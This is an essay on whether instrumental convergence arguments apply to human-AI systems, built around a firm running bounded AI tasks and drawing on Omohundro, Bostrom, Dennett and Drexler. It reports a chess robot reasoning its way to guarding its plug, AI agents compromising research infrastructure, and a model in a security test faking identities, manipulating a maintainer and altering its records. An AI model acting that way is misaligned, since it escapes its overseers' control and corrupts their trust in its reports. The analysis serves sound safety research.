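# Whether a human-AI system is the right unit for instrumental convergence arguments

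## The argument and the systems it might apply to

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as resources and survival, serve most final goals, and that most agents will therefore pursue them. It is the usual reason given in writing about AI risk for expecting a capable AI system to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The claim is about agents, and each classic example has a single agent, a machine that looks for ways to reach its goal and acts on what it finds.

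In much AI work, by contrast, a person gives an AI system a job with a budget and an end point, checks the result, and then assigns the next job. The AI may have no goal beyond the job, while the person may have very large ones. Is there an agent here that the argument applies to, and if so, what is it? One candidate is the human-AI system, meaning one or more people and the AI systems they direct, taken as a whole.

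### Why different goals lead to the same means

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Almost nobody files a tax return for its own sake. A violinist and a property developer want quite different things from life, but both file because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their goals. One can therefore predict that a stranger probably files a tax return without knowing their ambitions. The tax return example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

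The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the underlying argument a few years earlier. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, where a drive is a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His stock example is a robot that plays chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces each drive to a conditional. If the goal is good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then the robot should try to stay on. If more resources would improve its chess, it should try to get more of them. Similar conditionals give it reasons to resist a change of goal, copy itself and improve its own algorithms. Omohundro allows that this fails for some perverse goals, such as turning oneself off, but thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems.

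Behind the conditionals stands a theory of choice. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is an average of those numbers that weights each outcome by its probability, given the action:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action for which this sum is highest. Suppose the chess robot gets one unit of utility per game won. It expects to win 1,000 games this year if it keeps running, but its operators have a one-in-five chance of unplugging it on the first day. Leaving the plug alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1,000, or 800. If guarding the plug removes the risk but takes up time in which the robot would have won 50 games, guarding has an expected utility of 950. The robot therefore guards the plug, even though its utility function doesn't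 mention survival. This result depends on the horizon. If only the current game counts, and the operators almost never unplug anything mid-game, guarding the plug is a waste of attention.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended the example of the same robot to serious crimes. The robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. This argument assumes that the robot's utility function contains only chess, and he says explicitly that nothing in it counts against murder. He models advanced systems as maximisers of expected utility because of a coherence argument. According to Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on the 2008 paper, a system that chooses in any other way can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values.

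Bostrom is more guarded about scope. He argues that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, and concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He qualifies several of these. Self-preservation is instrumentally valuable when an agent's final goal extends some way into the future. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. An agent among competitors of similar power may find that acquiring resources is not worthwhile, or that the others already hold them.

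A modest goal does not by itself keep an agent from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to verify the count, then to verify the verification, and so on for as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Each check adds much less expected utility than the last, but never quite zero. Preventing this would require a penalty for further effort or a condition that ends the pursuit.

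### From what would help to what an agent will do

Bostrom's statement moves from what would help an agent to what agents will do. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that this move, and a further one that arguments for catastrophe need, deserve separate treatment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

1. Goal Realization: there are several things whose attainment would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
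2. Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is easy to believe. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search through possible proofs. Their own definition of instrumental convergence covers only what is useful, and they treat the pursuit of useful things as something one might then expect of advanced systems that have goals. They think the assumption that AI systems will have goals at all may need more scrutiny.

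Thorstad does not dispute that money is useful to him. He denies that he would therefore rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals, and will not always sacrifice the rest for the sake of one. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a good deal harder to establish, since plenty of people chase money, few rob banks, and hardly any try for permanent control over humanity, which most would find unappealing even if they thought they could get it. (His paper goes on to argue that neither the leading informal argument nor the best-known power-seeking theorem, a mathematical result about which actions most goals favour, gets as far as catastrophe.)

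He points out that Goal Pursuit is a claim about agents rather than goals, which bears directly on human-AI systems. The choice of unit therefore matters more as the claims get stronger. Extra money helps increase profits whether a person, a program or a firm holds it, so the usefulness of power hardly depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. Pursuit does depend on the boundary, because something must have the goal, recognise that the means would serve it, and act. Catastrophic pursuit depends on it in a second way as well, because how far an agent would go depends on what else it values, and that depends on what the agent includes. If the agent is the AI model alone, the scruples of the person who instructs it are part of the environment, whereas if the agent is the two together, those scruples are among the agent's own values.

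Writers differ on which systems the argument covers. Omohundro applies the drives to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including biological minds, committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. Others consider a single machine. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, for example, restates Bostrom's thesis by imagining one superintelligent agent called Sia.

It is harder to tell whether the argument in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies to human-AI systems. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that have objectives, use a model of the world to plan how to reach them, and carry out those plans. Such a system need not maximise expected utility, and it may consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans in this sense. It may also plan only when it has a task and have no objectives otherwise. The argument could therefore apply to an agent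 that is distributed and only intermittently active. But Carlsmith is concerned with non-human agents, and he classes corporations and nations as human agents because people are a central part of them, though he adds that this need not make them innocuous. A firm in which AI does nearly all the work while one person makes the decisions could be classed as either human or non-human.

### An owner and a long series of tasks

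The owner of one such firm sells kitchen equipment and wants her profits to grow without limit. This goal is open-ended, meaning that more time and resources can always serve it further. She is also the principal, the person who chooses the AI's tasks and on whose behalf it works. Each task she assigns is bounded, meaning that it has a fixed scope, a budget and an end, after which the AI pursues nothing further. Each task ends with a deliverable, which she approves or sends back.

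Suppose a firm gives an AI system forty dollars' worth of computing time to list suppliers that might be for sale. The run ends when the system delivers the list and someone at the firm approves it. The next run estimates what three of the suppliers are worth, another drafts an offer for one of them, and another compares loans to pay for it. After several thousand such tasks, the firm owns its suppliers, most of the warehouses in the region and a lobbying office, although no single run had a wider scope than a report or a contract.

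The budget and the end supply what the paperclip maker lacked. The example also avoids a difficulty that Bales and colleagues raise, which is that a means may serve most possible goals but not the ones future systems actually have. Here the goal is known, and resources plainly serve it. Power has accumulated on any reading of the story, but it remains unclear which thing, if any, was seeking it.

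There are at least five candidates, and the argument yields a different forecast for each:

- The AI model, meaning the trained system behind all the runs: if it has lasting goals of its own, it will tend to protect them and gather resources for them, quite possibly against the owner's interests.
- One task run: it will seek at most what helps with the present deliverable, such as a bigger budget or wider access to the firm's files, and nothing that pays off only after approval.
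- The owner: she will accumulate money and influence much as ambitious people did before AI, and the AI systems count among her resources.
- The owner and the AI together: the whole will accumulate power with her ambition and the AI's skill, and will also tend to preserve the arrangement itself, including its access to models and its funds for computing.
- The procedure that selects plans, wherever in the firm it sits: for most goals that someone might feed into it, plans that gather resources will tend to come out on top, and nobody has to identify an agent to predict this.

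Bostrom suggests a way to choose the unit, though for a different case. He imagines a population of software agents that switch bodies, swap memories and rewrite their own personalities until they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of persons. He thinks that, for some purposes, it might be better to distinguish the processes in such a soup by their final values than by their bodies or memories, and he calls the resulting units "teleological threads". In the kitchen-equipment firm, the obvious thread is profit, which would run through the owner and every task. But Bostrom's threads consist of processes that have final values, and a task run may have none beyond its deliverable. Omohundro's work suggests a simpler description. He expects systems to create proxy agents that promote their utilities, and if the runs are the owner's proxies, she can be the agent without being merged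 with them.

The forecast for the owner and the forecast for the whole both have the firm buying warehouses, but they differ if the owner changes her mind. Suppose she decides at sixty that she has enough money and would rather go sailing. If she is the agent, she has given up a final goal, as people often do. If the agent is the whole, and its final goal is ever-growing profit, then her change of heart threatens its goal-content integrity, and the whole has an instrumental reason to prevent it. But nothing in the example could prevent it, because the AI systems pursue nothing between tasks and she assigns the tasks. So either the whole never had a goal beyond whatever she happened to want, or the firm needs parts that the example leaves out, such as shareholders who can replace her or AI systems with standing instructions to keep profits growing.

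There are three positions on whether a human-AI system is the right unit. The first is that the whole system is an agent, and the argument applies to it as it would to a single machine. The second, close to the engineer Eric Drexler's view that advanced AI need not have goals of its own, is that a person using a set of bounded AI services does not add up to an agent. The third concerns how plans are chosen rather than whether the system is an agent. In particular, it concerns whether the choice procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing the goal it is given can redirect its outcome. Three questions help test these positions. When does attributing a goal to the whole system help predict what it will do? Do coherence arguments apply to a combination of a person and AI systems, or only to its members? Do the power-seeking theorems, whose formal setting has one decision-maker with one set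 of preferences, apply to such a combination?

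## The case for treating people and their AI systems as one agent

On the first position, the owner of the kitchen-equipment firm and the AI systems she uses make up one agent with one goal. The argument for this runs in four steps:

1. People and firms hold open-ended goals, such as ever-growing profit.
2. They choose each bounded task because it serves those goals.
3. The easiest way to predict the resulting sequence of tasks is to attribute the goal to the whole human-AI system.
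4. Anything that is predictable in this way should value power as other agents do, because power serves its goal.

If all four steps hold, instrumental convergence applies to the human-AI system even though every AI task within it ends on schedule. Omohundro accepts something close to the last step, since he expects the drives he describes to appear in committees and companies as well as in machines.

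The claim about open-ended goals needs little defence if it is only about some people. The kitchen-equipment owner has an open-ended goal, but a person who uses AI to pay off a mortgage does not, so the argument doesn't apply to her. Whether people really choose the tasks is a question of fact, and the answer has been changing quickly. The claim about prediction is the philosophical one, because it assumes that a whole can have a goal that most or even all of its parts lack.

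### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard defence of that assumption. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended, so we predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

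His main example is a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move by tracing the electricity, and even its designers may struggle to predict it from the program. But a decent player can often predict the move by assuming that the computer wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

Dennett argues in *True Believers* (1981) that having beliefs and desires simply consists in being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. Ward (2025) applies this idea to AI systems in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*. He counts a system as an agent to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful. He regards this as essentially the same as saying that the system adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. Neither account requires a component inside the system that holds the goal.

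On Dennett's view, a system can have a goal that its parts lack. He tells of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true, and an opponent could have used it, but no line of the program contained anything like a rule about early queens. The tendency arose from many parts that were each doing something else. Dennett thinks that minds in general are built this way, from parts that do simpler jobs than the whole and are themselves made of simpler parts, down to jobs that a machine could do. A woman may want a promotion without her visual cortex wanting one. So, on his view, the fact that a task run pursues nothing after its deliverable is no objection to treating a person and their AI systems as one agent.

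Suppose a port strike cuts off the firm's supply of steel pans. A rival who thinks of the firm as seeking profit can predict, without knowing any of its tasks, that it will look for pans elsewhere and pay more for them during the strike. He may predict less well if he thinks only about the owner, who has never heard of the Polish wholesaler the firm will order from by the afternoon. An AI run found the wholesaler last spring and saved the name in a file, which another run will read when she asks for alternatives. The prediction depends on both the owner's wish for profit and this knowledge, which isn't in anyone's head. This seems to be the best reason for attributing the goal to the whole system and not just to her.

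Attributing a goal to a system is useful only if it yields predictions that a simpler description would not (formal tests of this come later). Dennett illustrates this with a lectern. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move, but everyone already expects that of a lectern. In the kitchen-equipment firm, a simpler description is usually available too. "She wants profit, and she gets good advice" predicts most of what the firm does, including the Polish order, though not which wholesaler is involved. Dennett's account makes it equally legitimate to treat the whole system or the owner alone as an agent, and the choice depends on which attribution predicts more.

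### List and Pettit's conditions for group agency

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on its environment when the two don't match. Their simplest example is a small robot on a table that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and stands them up. A group can meet the same conditions even if no single member has all of the group's states.

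List has since taken this further, according to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. List thinks agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". He also thinks firms, courts and states are literally agents, because social science represents them as goal-directed and could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. If he is right, an agent made partly of people and partly of software would not be especially odd.

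The kitchen-equipment firm appears to qualify as an agent. Its valuations, supplier lists and loan comparisons represent how things are. The owner's wish for profit and the order in which she assigns tasks specify how things should be. The runs and her approvals supply the capacity to act. When the warehouse gets too small, one run looks for a bigger one, another drafts the lease, and she approves it. This corrects a mismatch between how things are and how they should be, and is at least as sophisticated as what the robot with the cylinders does.

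It is less clear that the firm itself, rather than someone in it, meets the conditions. The files affect what happens only when a run reads them, and a run reads them only because the owner has ordered something. Everything in the firm that specifies how things should be comes from her.

List and Pettit's best-known argument is about groups that don't reduce to one member in this way. Suppose the owner takes on two partners. The three agree to buy a supplier if and only if the price is fair and the loan is affordable, and then they vote.

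| | Is the price fair? | Is the loan affordable? | Should the firm buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First partner | Yes | No | No |
| Second partner | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each partner's judgments are consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict the agreed rule, so the firm can't adopt the majority view on all three questions. If it votes on the reasons and lets the decision follow, it buys a supplier that two of its three partners would have turned down. Someone who knew only each partner's view of the purchase would wrongly expect the firm to decline it. List and Pettit argue that a group that wants consistent judgments must sometimes depart from what most of its members think.

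AI can put the owner in much the same position without any partners. One run judges whether a supplier's price is fair, another judges whether the loan is affordable, and her rule is to buy the supplier when both answers are yes. She may then buy one that she would have rejected if she had spent an evening reading its accounts. The firm's judgment then differs from hers even though she is the only person in it. Fourie describes an older theory, from the philosopher Peter French, on which such cases are normal for companies. French held that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules combine the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. A queue of AI tasks with an approval rule at the end does this on a smaller scale.

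Manuel Velasquez, the strongest critic of this tradition in Fourie's account, replies that actions always originate in members. In his view, a corporation shapes and carries out its members' intentions but has its own only in an "as-if" sense. People ascribe intentions to it by analogy, or because an institution such as the law has decided to treat it as if it had them. This matters less than one might expect for forecasting power-seeking, because a corporation that buys every warehouse in a region leaves its competitors with none, whether or not its intentions are real. But if all the intentions belong to members, one might predict a firm's behavior better by studying what each member wants than by assigning the firm a goal. Economists have long debated these two methods.

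### The firm as an agent or a set of contracts

Long before AI, firms were dividing open-ended goals into jobs for people who did not share those goals. A clerk who copies invoices until five o'clock need not care about the company's profits, yet economists routinely model the company as if it maximised them. Milton Friedman defended this practice in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) by comparing firms to the leaves on a tree. One can predict roughly where leaves will grow by supposing that each seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given its neighbours, though leaves do not seek anything. Similarly, firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and calculated the most profitable course, though few managers do the calculation. Friedman argued that this happens because firms that stray too far from such behaviour tend to go out of business.

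This is close to Dennett's view, with competition added to explain why the prediction works. That explanation applies only partly to human-AI systems. Competition takes time to weed out firms that don't behave like profit-maximisers, and a way of working that is a year or two old has faced little competition.

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling describe a firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among owners, managers, workers, suppliers and customers. They compare its behaviour to a market's, since both result from many people with conflicting objectives reaching an equilibrium. People rarely attribute motives to the wheat market, and Jensen and Meckling think it is a mistake to attribute them to firms.

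Their central example shows what one misses by doing so. A manager who owns the whole firm pays for his own comforts. If he spends a dollar of the firm's money on a nicer office, he is a dollar poorer, so he spends it only if the office is worth that much to him. Now he sells 40 per cent of the shares. The same dollar costs him 60 cents, and he will buy any comfort worth more than that. In general, a manager who keeps a share $\alpha$ of the firm goes on spending until

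$$\text{value to him of one more dollar of comforts}=\alpha$$

so that he spends more as his share falls. Profits go down, although nothing has happened to the goal that an economist would attribute to the firm. The explanation lies in who bears which costs. Outside shareholders can see this coming, so they pay less for their shares and spend money on watching him. Jensen and Meckling add together what the owners spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains after both. They call the total agency costs, where "agency" means acting on someone else's behalf.

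A firm that runs on bounded AI tasks should have rather low agency costs, because an AI run that pursues nothing beyond its deliverable won't spend the firm's resources on itself. Agency costs are the main practical reason not to model a firm as a single profit-seeker, so the model should fit the kitchen-equipment firm better than it fits a company with five hundred employees. But this also creates a problem for the first position, because it leaves less need to treat the firm as an agent. If no part of the firm has aims that compete with the owner's, her aims and her tools explain nearly everything the firm does.

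Real AI systems do not always keep to their tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in July the company shut down a service used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An employer with such systems has to pay for monitoring, much as shareholders do.

The report also describes an episode that bears on goal attribution. In August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted it to higher-security environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. Someone taking the intentional stance would expect this of an agent that wants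 progress in AI and finds one route partly blocked. Jensen and Meckling could also explain it as the result of many researchers' separate decisions, with some using the chips that others' stalled projects had left free. OpenAI mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the computing power. Since both accounts predict the same shift, the episode gives little support to one over the other.

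Firms also provide a test of whether something that behaves as if it had a goal will value power accordingly, and the result is awkward. A firm that sought only profit would hand its owners any cash that it could not invest well. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986), Jensen argued that managers would rather keep the cash and expand the firm beyond its most profitable size, partly because growth puts more resources under their control. Some of the power-seeking that one sees in companies would then come from people inside them, at the expense of the goal that economists attribute to the whole. Anyone who reasoned from that goal would rightly predict growth, but would predict too little of it. Bounded runs have no such interest in a larger empire, so a human-AI firm might actually hoard less than an ordinary one. Its owner could still spend her dividends on a second firm. (Whose power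 would grow is a question for the discussion of the power-seeking theorems.)

### Who chose the tasks in 2026

In the example so far, the owner chooses every task by assumption. AI companies offer the most detailed evidence on what happens in practice, because they use their own systems heavily to build the next ones and have begun to publish figures.

In September 2026 Anthropic released an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as collaboration, where AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as the level where AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude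 led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so about 64 per cent or more of the total was still under close human direction.

An AI system that "leads" a task in this sense has not chosen the task, because somebody wrote the prompt. A system would start choosing tasks at AL5, where it would identify a problem, determine what work it called for, and then develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic puts none of the work it measured at that level. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is therefore compatible with people choosing all the tasks, but it suggests that they specify them in less detail, which leaves more decisions about means to Claude.

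These are Anthropic's own figures, and Claude helped produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI divided the work, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

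OpenAI's September report is also a company's account of itself. In it, OpenAI announces an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

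Two of its measurements bear on that statement. First, OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produced into six phases of research. The first phase, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, and it made up a minimal fraction of the output. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision such as "Drop the second experiment" takes four words, while the code for an experiment may run to thousands of lines. Second, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. That figure doesn't separate changes of direction from minor fixes such as correcting a file name.

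Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports newer figures that OpenAI published in November. The estimated rate at which agents completed two-to-four-hour tasks on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. This makes capability harder to measure, but it also shows that researchers decide which tasks the agents do.

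The same report includes researchers' accounts of where ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they identified as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said they had come up with the main idea themselves, but it started to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher, as Infobae also reports, had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. These are the recollections of a small number of employees, and credit for an idea that came up in conversation is hard to divide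 even between two people.

METR, an outside evaluator of AI capabilities, reached a similar view of the other company, Anthropic, after examining its internal data and interviewing its staff between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guesses that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up in October. It found that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

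On this evidence people at both companies were still choosing most of what their AI systems worked on in the autumn of 2026. They were choosing in larger units, though, and seeing less of what happened inside each one. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people, or one in 2,000. (Researchers also supervise the agents that they start themselves, so this isn't the only human check.)

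### What follows if people choose less

As long as the owner picks each task, anyone can learn the human-AI system's goal by asking her. The argument relies on this to infer the system's goal from her open-ended goal. But suppose she gets tired of thinking up tasks and has an AI run propose twenty every week. At first she rejects half of them. After a year she approves the list with barely a look, and her answer may no longer describe the system's goal.

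In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) understand an AI system's autonomy as its capacity to act without external direction or control. They note that this direction usually comes from one or more people but can come from another AI system. In the kitchen-equipment firm, most runs now take their direction from the Monday list. The planning run ranks its proposals by expected sales because the firm's records track sales better than anything else. The firm opens new branches, cuts its prices and doubles its turnover while its margins shrink.

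An outsider would now predict the firm's behavior better by assuming that it aims for higher sales than by assuming that it shares the owner's goal of higher profit. Neither the owner nor the planning run, which ends once it has delivered its list, has the goal of higher sales. The case for treating the whole as the agent is therefore much stronger than it was when the owner chose everything. But the outsider can no longer learn the goal from the owner's ambition and has to infer it from what the firm does, which might fit a goal with a natural limit, several alternating goals, or no goal for long.

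A person's scruples may likewise fail to restrain the whole system, because they can affect only the choices she sees. A system that includes a scrupulous person can therefore still behave like an unscrupulous agent if nobody puts the relevant choices to her. Fourie describes a cyber-security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, created several fake identities. It tried to manipulate the maintainer of a piece of software into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The people who set the task presumably would not have chosen those means if they had decided each step themselves.

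If the planning run now starts automatically every Monday and the firm treats the owner's silence as approval, the firm will go on opening branches after she decides at sixty to go sailing, which it would not have done before. So far, nothing in the firm would try to stop her from cancelling the Monday run. The expansion continues as a forgotten magazine subscription does, so its persistence doesn't by itself show that the firm is an agent protecting its goal against her change of heart, though an observer might take it that way.

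## The case that a system of AI services is not one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the fullest defence of the second position, that AI systems that each do limited jobs for people do not add up to an agent, however many there are and however capable each one is. He wrote against an assumption he often met in informal discussions of AI safety, that we can, should or even must treat a system of rational AI agents as a single agent. He thinks the case for this assumption is extraordinarily weak.

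His alternative is a world of "comprehensive AI services". A service does a task for a client, such as translating a letter or designing a car part. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection could grow until it covers practically everything a single superintelligent machine might do, including AI research. No service would need to pursue anything beyond its own task.

Drexler thinks the assumption that an AI system is a rational agent comes from biology. Theorists who make it leave out human values and limits, but they still expect intelligence to guide a system's decisions as a mind guides an animal's. Animals have to exist continuously, learn from their own experience and act in the world to survive. Developers can instead train an AI system on pooled data, start a copy when someone needs it and stop it afterwards. Drexler grants that others have argued persuasively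 that AI development tends towards mind-like systems, by design or by accident, but he doubts that this holds for most of the highly capable systems people could build.

### Why capable services need not seek power

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern seems to count against this view. If an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A well-made AI service ought to be consistent, so it must apparently be maximising something, and power would probably help it do so.

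Drexler replies that a system can meet the conditions trivially. An agent breaks them only if its choices fit no utility function at all. An agent that does nothing makes no choices that could fail to fit. An agent that values all outcomes equally fits a function that gives each of them the same number. And if an agent acts only once, and picks $a$, its entire record fits

$$U(x)=1 \ \text{ if } x=a, \qquad U(x)=0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

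Inconsistency requires at least two choices, so a run that recommends a supplier and then ends can't be inconsistent. A utility function fitted to that one choice is also useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down until the run has made its recommendation.

He makes the same point about systems that work as fixed functions. A translation system that takes in one text, returns another and remembers nothing may draw on any amount of knowledge about the world. Its translations can serve the client well or badly, but they can't violate the theorem's conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a highly intelligent system must have far-reaching goals.

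The next argument starts from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, Drexler says, a very intelligent system can have goals so limited that seeking power would not help achieve them. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent would not give it one. The limits have to cover time and resources as well as subject, because Omohundro showed with his chess robot that a narrow subject isn't enough. Under such limits, long-term power-seeking is wasteful, and developers who train for efficiency can suppress even planning for it.

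A small calculation shows how a deadline does this. Suppose that a run in the kitchen-equipment firm has $T$ hours left and could spend $c$ of them getting access to faster computers, which would then speed up its work by a fraction $s$. It gets more done by doing so only if

$$(1+s)(T-c)>T, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T>\frac{(1+s)\,c}{s}$$

If the access takes six hours to get and speeds up the work by 10 per cent, a run gets more done only if it has more than 66 hours left. A run with an eight-hour limit would get less done. But a more capable run might get the same access in half an hour, and would then benefit if it had more than five and a half hours left. Deadlines therefore offer less protection as systems get better at acquiring resources, and budgets and permissions have to provide more of it. In the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the model created fake identities to get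 malicious code approved, which shows that a limited assignment doesn't guarantee that a model will use limited means.

Suppose, however, that the services do have real goals. Drexler points out that there is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents. Imagine one run that drafts offers for suppliers and another that looks for reasons to turn them down. Buying is worth 10 to the drafter and waiting is worth 4, while the critic's numbers are 0 and 5. Buying wins on the total, by 10 to 9. If one doubles the critic's numbers, the critic would still make exactly the same choices, but now waiting wins by 14 to 10. Nothing about the two runs settles which total is the right one. (Theorems on combining preferences, which come later, make the difficulty more precise.)

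Rational agents can also reach outcomes that are worse for all of them than some alternative. Drexler thinks a client may welcome conflict among services, because a service that proposes and one that criticises can be more useful together than two that agree.

He considers it even more fundamental that someone who deals with several agents can choose which of them to talk to. The owner can ask one system what a supplier is worth and then ask a competing system, which hasn't seen the first answer. A single agent would know about both questions and could make its answers match. Modeling the two systems as one agent therefore assumes a restriction on the owner that doesn't exist.

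Drexler concedes that people could still combine services into a system that behaves like a unitary agent in every respect. He adds that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems, so the unplanned emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern". The firm whose planning run drifts from profit to sales, while its owner approves the weekly list unread, may be a mild case of this. Drexler expects such surprises to be routine, so he thinks researchers would learn about them gradually instead of facing one dominant machine without warning.

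Drexler also expects much of what instrumental convergence predicts to happen anyway. Software stays in use by being useful and by not breaking itself. AI systems gain resources by offering services that people pay for, or by theft and fraud. Competition improves technology through many separate projects. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, a word for the way plants grow towards light, and he thinks that together they would advance most of the ends that Bostrom lists, even if no AI agent were pursuing them. He says one can speak of a "will" here much as one can speak of the will of an economy, which may be useful but doesn't make the economy an agent.

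Dennett would answer that if describing a system as having a goal reliably predicts its behavior, there is nothing more to having one. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "goal". The rest matters in practice, because an agent that plans will look for a way around whatever blocks it, including a new law, whereas a tropism should weaken once the local incentives behind it change.

### Plans from machines, choices by people

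*Reframing Superintelligence* says relatively little about how to organise services for a large project. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler contrasts a single agent, which makes its own plans and carries them out, with an "open agency" that separates these jobs. Someone prompts several generative models with a goal, and the models return alternative plans, most of which will go unused. Other systems criticise and compare the plans. Once a plan is chosen, task-oriented agents carry it out in small steps with schedules and budgets, while separate systems monitor the results and suggest revisions. In his example of a trip, the bounded task is making the reservations.

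A planning model that gets its goal from a prompt has no lasting goal that would lead it to resist a different one in the next prompt. Drexler adds that he is describing roles, and that one very capable model could in principle fill all of them. The proposal therefore does not depend on AI being weak, but designers have to ensure that the critics are independent.

*The Resource Frame*, which Drexler first published in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, adds an argument about where drives come from. Evolution removed creatures that failed to preserve themselves, whereas training adjusts an AI system to do tasks well, and the system's own survival isn't part of the objective. Language models do learn from text by and about people who want power and fear death, and can reproduce such behaviour when the context prompts it. Drexler considers this learned behaviour easier to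 change than a drive around which everything else is organised. He accepts instrumental convergence arguments when a system meets their condition of acting on final goals, not merely reasoning about them.

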